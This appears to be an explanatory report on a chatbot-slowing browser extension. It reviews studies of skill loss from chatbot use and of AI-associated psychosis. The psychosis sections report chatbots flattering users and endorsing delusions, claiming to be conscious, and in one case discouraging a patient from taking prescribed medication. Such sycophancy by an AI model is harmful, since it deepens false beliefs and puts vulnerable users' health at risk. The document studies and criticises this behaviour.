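Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes on a task in the company's data centre and then writes a 300-token report. Slow LLM would add 45 seconds to the display of the report, or about 2 per cent of the total time. A user who left the page open and went to lunch would come back to a complete report and never know that it had been slow. Even a user who stayed would have expected to wait. The extension works by making people impatient, and someone who has handed over a whole task has less reason to be impatient about the last few sentences.

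Some of this work has also moved out of the browsers Lavigne's extension can reach. In August 2026 Anthropic added a web browser to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside the Claude desktop app. Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* that users no longer need Anthropic's own Chrome extension for many routine tasks. Installing Slow LLM in Chrome has no effect on what Claude does in a separate app, though Chrome was a sensible choice for Lavigne because it still accounted for close to 70 per cent of web traffic.

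The network version could hinder an agent much more, depending on where the agent runs. An agent on the user's own computer sends the model a request at every step and waits for the reply before continuing. If a task took 100 steps, and each reply took 61 seconds instead of six, the total wait would grow from ten minutes to about an hour and forty minutes. The delay would occur only if the agent contacted an address that Lavigne's DNS server redirects, and companies often give programs a different address from the one people visit in a browser.

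## Do people lose skills by relying on chatbots?

Several experiments have found that people tend to learn less when a chatbot does their practice for them, at least over short periods. Researchers have much less evidence that people lose skills they already had, which is what Lavigne means when he talks about people forgetting basic things. The "massive de-skilling event" advertised on *SLOW LLM* combines these two claims with a separate worry that people who are used to help give up sooner without it.

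Forgetting a skill, never learning it and giving up too soon need different remedies. Adults who have forgotten long division can usually relearn it faster than a child learns it. Students who never learned it may not realize what they don't know. People who could do the sum but quit after ten seconds need patience more than lessons.

Failing to learn, forgetting and giving up call for different tests. Researchers can detect a failure to learn by comparing beginners who practised with and without a chatbot. To show that people forget, researchers have to measure the same people before and after they start relying on a tool. To measure giving up, researchers take the help away and watch whether people keep trying.

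### Skills people already had

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine and doesn't involve a chatbot. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without this software, before and after they began using it routinely in other procedures. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, as Sánchez reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

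The doctors were finding adenomas about a fifth less often. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Sánchez treats such results as a reason for further research, not as proof.

A longer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. On average, the final phase came about a year after the start for experienced doctors and two years after it for the others. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 31.9 per cent of procedures before they had the software, 39.5 per cent with it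 and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures were practically the same. The rate for the six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent throughout.

This is reassuring, but three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and two years of ordinary practice might have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

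Both studies could be right. Budzyń's doctors were still using the software for some procedures when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be more like a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge. Forgetting how to structure an argument would be a different sort of loss, and detecting it would require a study of chatbot users over months or years.

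### People who are still learning

The evidence about learners is stronger and mostly concerns chatbots. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some practised without AI. Others used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, either as an ordinary chatbot or as a tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer.

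*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports that the ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. When the researchers took both away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised alone (for example, about 50 marks instead of 60). Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised alone.

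The random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the lower scores. But the trial covered only a few topics at one school, and the test covered material the students had just practised. The trial shows that students using the chatbot learned less from those lessons, but they may well catch up later in the school year.

Experienced workers have to learn again whenever they meet something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

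The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper gives this as 17 per cent, but 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. People with the assistant weren't significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably why they did better. This is about as close as an experiment has come to testing Lavigne's idea that difficulty is part of learning.

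The study was small, and the quiz came straight after the work. The programmers also had little reason to study Trio, since they were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as possible. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but 48 of the 52 had at least four years of coding experience.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first trial run, 35 per cent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter of the no-AI group still used it. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

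#### Ten years of mathematics homework

Experiments like these can't show whether students in general are learning less. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied that question using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to hand to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

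After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, students began to spend less time on word problems, while the time they spent on graph problems held steady. Over eleven quarters, the fall relative to graph problems reached 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students. Fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, showed no change. In placement tests for college mathematics, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised. If they had become quicker at mathematics, they would have sped up in both settings.

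The researchers then looked at whether students could answer the questions. Some placement tests include extra questions that the software assigns at random, which makes them a fair sample. When students were supervised, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 per cent of students used to get a question right, about 53 per cent now would. When students were unsupervised, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

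It is hard to think of anything except AI that would make students do better alone and worse under observation. But the researchers followed problems over time rather than individual students, so they can't show that the students who used chatbots were the ones who did worse. The estimate is also imprecise, since the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

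#### Programmers who practise for contests

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses the records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, between 2018 and 2025. Users whose records showed more of a practice pattern that the study links to AI generally improved more slowly, but those who had qualified for elite contests, where AI is banned, did not. The study's proposed explanation is that these contests select people who use AI alongside their practice rather than as a replacement for it. Nobody assigned these programmers to use AI, so the ones who turned to it may have already been losing interest.

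### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help makes people less willing to try. The researchers ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, each lasting about 15 minutes. One group worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, with a button to skip any of them.

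| Problems | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues ran the second fractions experiment to fix a flaw in the first. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. This was also the largest of the three experiments, so the evidence that people solve fewer problems is stronger than the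 evidence that they give up more.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just seen a machine solve problems in seconds find their own pace unbearably slow. That seems plausible, but people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant and there was no penalty for skipping. The researchers tested them immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even an hour.

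Practice is a more likely explanation than forgetting for the second experiment's results, even though everyone in it had shown that they could do a simple fraction problem. The people without AI had just done eleven problems by themselves and were warmed up, while many of the others had been copying answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment that varied how easily people could get help with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse on a final set of puzzles without it. Since people chose whether to ask, some of those who did may already have been weaker at puzzles.

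In the most famous study in this area, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025) recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 54 people who wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory and attention, according to *PAUSE* (2026). They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna's team called this "cognitive debt" and reported that it persisted when ChatGPT users wrote unaided in a later, final session. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained for that session.

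In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulate Kosmyna's team but argue for a more conservative reading of the results. That caution is justified, because people who let ChatGPT write their essay are doing less, so lower brain activity is to be expected. The poor recall is more interesting because it suggests that they retained little of the text. Neither finding shows that people became worse writers. Showing that would require comparing the quality of their unaided essays before and after a long period of using ChatGPT.

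### Tutors that raised scores

Chatbots can also help people learn. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks questions, in about half their lessons. The other classes carried on as usual.

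Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, which would move a student from the middle of the class to 60th place out of 100, counting from the bottom. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the tests.

In the trial, a teacher introduced each topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had found. Only 2.1 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from Gemini and how much from the lesson plan, and Google itself gives the teachers much of the credit.

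Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. If the relationship Google reports holds evenly across the class, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. A tutor that mainly helps strong students could raise the average while leaving behind the students who most need to learn.

Li, Bray and colleagues think it matters who designs the tool. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), they report on 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in courses such as statistics and data analysis. They asked instructors to invent their own uses of AI and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams without AI, usually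 on paper and under supervision, rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

This is the broadest of the trials, and it measures what students could do unaided at the end of a course. But it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots leave skills unharmed. Students in the classes that waited could presumably use ChatGPT at home, so the trial compares a well-designed tool with whatever students were already doing. An instructor who spends weeks rethinking a course may also teach it better, with or without AI. Li and colleagues say they had too few classes to tell which designs worked.

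Smaller trials also report gains. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, and found equivalent improvement. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor along with their textbook. Those students learned more than the others and didn't read less.

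### Help that teaches and help that replaces effort

Most of these results make sense if students learn less when a chatbot does the part of the task they are supposed to be learning. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence for this because researchers assigned the chatbots at random. Both versions ran on the same model, but students learned less with the ordinary one, which would solve the problem for them. This harm largely disappeared with the tutor version, which left the solving to the students.

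Even so, KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that students with the tutor did far better during practice than students who had worked alone, but no better on the test. Hints can protect learning without improving it, and they can make students look much more capable during practice than they are in an exam.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and sorted those with the assistant by how they used it.

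| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
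| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the curious ones may have been better at learning to begin with. Still, the table suggests that people can learn from code a chatbot writes for them if they then work to understand it. It also suggests that spending longer doesn't help by itself, since the people who kept asking the AI to fix their errors took the most time and learned the least.

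Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their second experiment. About 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost exactly the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well in the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the people who wanted answers were worse at fractions, though they may have cared less about the task.

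Students sometimes learn more with a chatbot when they are told how to use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who had a chatbot and a structured way of questioning it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides. A chatbot without guidance made almost no difference.

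But the same paper describes a trial where guidance failed. Franco and colleagues taught some Esperanto to 572 students at the University of Nottingham, few of whom probably knew the language. Students with ChatGPT did about as well on the final test as students without it, whether or not they received written advice on using it to learn. Both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice questions than the group without it. The advice was a short page and the session lasted little more than half an hour, so students could easily have ignored it.

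One instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times, but it still gave away answers to the discussion questions. Students can also get around a tutor that offers only hints by opening ordinary ChatGPT in another tab.

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had to type a question and read the reply, and some spent several minutes working out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer tools called agents, which can complete a task without much conversation, but they didn't test this. The results from their slowest group also suggest that conversation doesn't always help people learn.

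### How massive is it, and who is affected?

Nobody has yet measured a "massive" event directly. Experiments can test whether people gain an ability, but only in fairly small groups. AI companies collect data on what millions of people do with AI, but it's hard to tell from those data what people could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this gap and does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. Combining the existing trials wouldn't settle the question, because they test such different things. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a running collection of trials of generative AI in mathematics, includes effects ranging from −0.40 to 1.56 standard deviations.

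The ALEKS records come closest to showing a change across a whole population. They suggest that many college students are somewhat worse at word problems than students were a few years ago, with the share of correct answers falling from 60 per cent to 53. If that is right, the loss is real and probably widespread, but it is far from a collapse of human ability.

The evidence that relying on chatbots weakens skills is strongest for older students who practise alone and use an ordinary chatbot to get answers. It is reasonably good for working programmers who let an AI do the work while they are learning something new. It is weak for people using skills they have had for years, where the best evidence comes from two studies of doctors using image-recognition software, with conflicting results. There is hardly any evidence either way for the everyday tasks that worry Lavigne, such as writing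 a letter or planning a week.

Lavigne may well be right to worry about his students, but the research suggests they are more likely never to have learned something than to have forgotten it.

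## What is "LLM-induced psychosis", and could a slower chatbot prevent it?

Lavigne's mock commercial also warns of "LLM-induced psychosis". Chatbots can encourage delusions, and doctors have described a few patients who became psychotic for the first time while using one heavily. It is much less certain that the chatbot made them ill. Slow LLM might lead such a person to talk to a chatbot less, but it wouldn't change the answers. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether slowing the answers helps.

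### Psychosis and delusions

Psychosis is a syndrome in which a person loses touch with reality. The main symptoms are delusions and hallucinations, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A hallucination here means seeing or hearing something that isn't there, unlike AI "hallucinations", which are false statements by chatbots.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". By this definition, someone who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about a train but changes their mind on seeing the timetable isn't deluded.

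Several of the published cases also involve mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people sleep very little and may believe they have extraordinary powers.

No diagnostic manual lists LLM-induced psychosis, which newspapers usually call "AI psychosis". "Induced" implies that the chatbot caused the illness, but psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) don't know how the two are related, so they prefer "AI-associated psychosis".

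### Cause, aggravation or symptom

Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, sees three possible relationships, as López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*:

- The chatbot sets off psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.
- The chatbot worsens an illness that the person already had or was going to develop, so that it starts sooner or becomes more severe.
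- Heavy chatbot use is a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania.

Slow LLM could help only if the chatbot contributes to the illness, and not if heavy use is merely a symptom.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, gives two examples in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). In the first, a person who is developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away probably wouldn't stop the schizophrenia. In the second, a patient has been managing an illness well until a pretend romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and they start avoiding people. Taking the chatbot away might help that patient considerably.

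Torous and two co-authors call the chatbot the "object" of the delusion in the first example and an "amplifier" in the second. They call it a "catalyst" if it triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, and a "co-author" if it helps develop a story that encourages someone to do something dangerous.

### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with the chatbot's tendency to agree and to make things up. Put together with other accounts, the process would go roughly like this:

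1. Someone who has used a chatbot for practical tasks starts to discuss personal matters and mentions an odd belief.
2. The chatbot agrees and adds details.
3. The person takes the agreement as evidence and becomes more certain.
4. They return with a stronger version of the belief, and the chatbot builds on what they have already written.
5. They sleep less and spend less time with people who would disagree.
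6. The belief becomes fixed.

Researchers have good evidence that chatbots agree too readily, a tendency they call sycophancy. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) attributes it partly to training on human feedback, which steers models towards agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm and whose conversations showed signs of delusion. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages. The researchers chose these people because they had reported harm, so the figure can't show how chatbots treat a typical user.

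Agreement can also make people more confident than they should be. Suppose someone gives a strange idea a 1 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 99) and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds:

odds after seven agreements = (1 ÷ 99) × 2⁷ = 128 ÷ 99

The person now thinks the idea has about a 56 per cent chance of being true. But agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everything isn't evidence, so the chance should still be 1 per cent.

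*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this kind of reasoning and tests it in an online experiment. People tried to find a hidden rule with help from a popular chatbot in its default state. They became more confident without getting closer to the right answer. This is far from psychosis, since most people will give up a wrong answer to a puzzle when shown the right one.

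*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looks for the feedback loop in the logs of real conversations that Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 per cent of their messages and chatbots in 28.6 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. This is evidence for the loop, at least for people who came to harm, although the logs don't show what else was happening in their lives.

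In experiments described below, long conversations made some models behave worse. Researchers have done less testing of what happens to users outside the chat. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that may come before a crisis. Clinicians see these harms together, but sleeplessness can be an early sign of mania as well as a cause of psychosis.

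### What doctors have seen

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation* summarises his reasoning that the conversation seems real and that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. He had no cases to report then, but psychiatrists have since published several.

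*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes the strongest case for a chatbot as a catalyst. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and had not taken drugs. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

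Even this case can't show that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Schizophrenia and related disorders typically emerge between the late teens and mid-twenties, and young people are also among the keenest users of AI, as Buck and Maheux (2026) point out in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Some of them will, by coincidence, fall ill while using chatbots heavily.

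Other patients had more obvious risk factors. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman treated at UCSF who came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". She had no history of psychosis, but she had barely slept for days, took prescribed stimulants and was inclined to magical thinking.

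*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on the chat transcript as well as the patient's history. A British man in his thirties took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights while talking to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug the hospital had prescribed, which he refused. It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting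 enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. But a chatbot can do harm without having caused the illness if its advice helps persuade a patient to refuse treatment.

#### Patient records

Case reports can't show how common the problem is, because doctors publish unusual cases. So Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In 11 of those cases, the harm mainly involved delusions. Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that the cases they found were "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. He also thought such records had increased over time partly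 because staff had become more aware of chatbots.

A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller share. It searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent, psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

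Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 chatbot users by the role the chatbot had played, using categories that Torous and his co-authors had proposed. The chatbot was an amplifier for 18 patients, the object of the delusion for six and a catalyst for only three. One patient fitted none of the categories. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but a chatbot can still amplify symptoms in such cases, because a first episode usually builds up gradually and symptoms can begin before a doctor sees them.

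*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) quotes Julia Sheffield, who worked on the study, as saying that people in this early phase are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, and would make them unusually receptive to a chatbot that always has an answer. Clinicians may also ask new patients more questions about recent habits than they ask long-term patients.

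The study found that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the cases, because more than half of the study period fell after that date and chatbots were gaining users throughout.

Torous's experience is consistent with the low numbers. When he read about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. He thinks chatbots very rarely act as a catalyst for psychosis.

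### Half a million people a week?

Much larger numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so the arithmetic is:

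0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and the same share of them would be more than 840,000 people. But OpenAI made its estimate in October 2025, and both the models and the users have changed since.

The 560,000 figure is OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of illness in their messages each week, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT makes ill. OpenAI warns that its system has to tolerate false alarms in order to find enough real cases. ChatGPT has so many users that if the system wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be healthy and only 160,000 would be ill. The system could also miss people who are ill but don't show it in what they type, so the true number might be higher.

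Many users would have been ill anyway. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so if ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it. Adding up the weekly figures over a year would also count some people repeatedly, since someone who is ill for two months could appear in eight or nine of them.

Counting the cases that chatbots cause would require a subtraction:

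cases caused = cases among users − cases the same people would have had without chatbots

OpenAI's estimate is a crude measure of only the first quantity on the right. To estimate the second, researchers would need a comparable group of people who didn't use chatbots.

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent. OpenAI's figure is about five times theirs, and even an exact match would have been a coincidence, because the two measure different things. Theirs is the share of Vanderbilt psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded chatbot-related psychosis over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT users whom software flagged in a week.

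Still, rare failures matter to a company of this size. If chatbots made matters worse for one in a hundred of those 560,000 people, that would be 5,600 people.

### Making the answers less agreeable

The most direct remedy is to change what the chatbot says. Researchers can test this without endangering anyone by sending a model messages like those a deluded user might send and grading its replies.

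Early tests found that chatbots responded poorly to signs of psychosis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used invented scenarios and found that models tended to perpetuate delusions and did too little to steer users towards safety. For JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, clinicians then graded replies to psychotic and ordinary prompts without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written them. All three versions often answered the psychotic prompts inappropriately, although GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used.

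In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead. They gave newer models 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and asked each model to write the next reply. Another model graded the replies. The table shows how often replies contained delusional content, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious.

| Who wrote the reply | Delusional content |
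|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The figure for the original chatbots is high because the researchers picked out harmful excerpts. OpenAI's models became worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then much better by GPT-5.4. A model with a low score in the table can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, produced little delusional content but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5 per cent of the replies that the researchers checked for this, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

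Extra computing time for "reasoning" made little difference. One reasoning trace from a larger Qwen model included a statement that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient, but then described the conversation as a story in which the model was alive through the user's love.

The length of the conversation did matter. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. They also estimated that every hundred earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's delusional content by about four percentage points. Delusions already in those messages didn't fully explain the increase. The test didn't include the memory features that carry information between conversations, so it didn't assess that part of the proposed mechanism.

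OpenAI reported that its October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the company's own rules 92 per cent of the time in a test of more than a thousand difficult conversations about mental health, up from 27 per cent for the August version. OpenAI used software to grade the answers, but clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers about psychosis, mania and similar conditions.

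Requiring a chatbot to be truthful may not prevent false beliefs, because it can still mislead users by choosing the true statements they want to hear. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between chatbots and users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The simulated users fell into false beliefs less often when the chatbot could give only true information, but some still did, and more did so as the chatbot became more sycophantic.

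These tests examined chatbots' replies, and none followed patients to see whether a better model kept them well. But there is now fairly strong evidence that companies can make chatbots less likely to encourage delusions.

### What a slower answer might change

Slow LLM delays a chatbot's replies without changing their content, so a chatbot that tells a sleepless man he is enlightened will still tell him so. In the calculation above, seven agreements raised the person's confidence from 1 to 56 per cent, whether they took ten minutes or an afternoon.

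Slowness could help by reducing the number of messages. Torous considers conversations of thousands of messages a risk, and the *DelusionEval* results suggest that models get worse as messages accumulate. The British patient described his conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply", and a delay would at least have made him wait for each reply.

How much it reduces the number depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the user spends 50 seconds reading every word of the 300-token answer from earlier, about 225 words, and then 20 seconds typing a reply.

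| Speed of the chatbot | Time per exchange | Exchanges per hour | Time for 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 seconds | 51 | 2 hours |
| Half-second pauses | 71 seconds | 51 | 2 hours |
| Two-second pauses | 221 seconds | 16 | 6 hours |

The half-second pauses change nothing, because the text still arrives about as fast as this person reads. With two-second pauses, the person can exchange only a third as many messages in an hour. But someone determined to finish a two-hour conversation would be up for six hours. If lost sleep helps make people ill, slowing the chatbot could make matters worse.

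So the outcome depends on whether people in this state give up. Impatience might protect someone who is idly curious about a strange idea, but a person who thinks they are in love with the chatbot, or about to save Europe, has a stronger reason to wait. In the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. This correlation doesn't show that romance kept people talking, but it suggests that some of the people at greatest risk are also the least likely to lose interest.

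Long sessions may be the wrong target. Buck and Maheux surveyed 846 young American adults who had used generative AI. Of those whose answers indicated an elevated risk of psychosis, 22.0 per cent used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9 per cent of the others. The share who typically spent over half an hour per session differed much less (13.3 and 10.4 per cent), and that difference could easily be due to chance. The survey can't show whether frequent use raises the risk or people at risk use chatbots more often. But it suggests that a tool aimed at long sessions would miss people who use a chatbot for ten minutes at a time, many times a day.

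A frustrated user might also switch to Grok or Gemini, which the browser extension doesn't slow. In the *DelusionEval* tests, the Grok and Gemini models in the table produced delusional content more than four times as often as GPT-5.4. Moore and colleagues caution against comparing companies' progress over time because the companies released their models at different times, and current chatbots may behave differently. Still, someone who installs the extension to protect a relative could push that relative towards a chatbot that agrees with them more.

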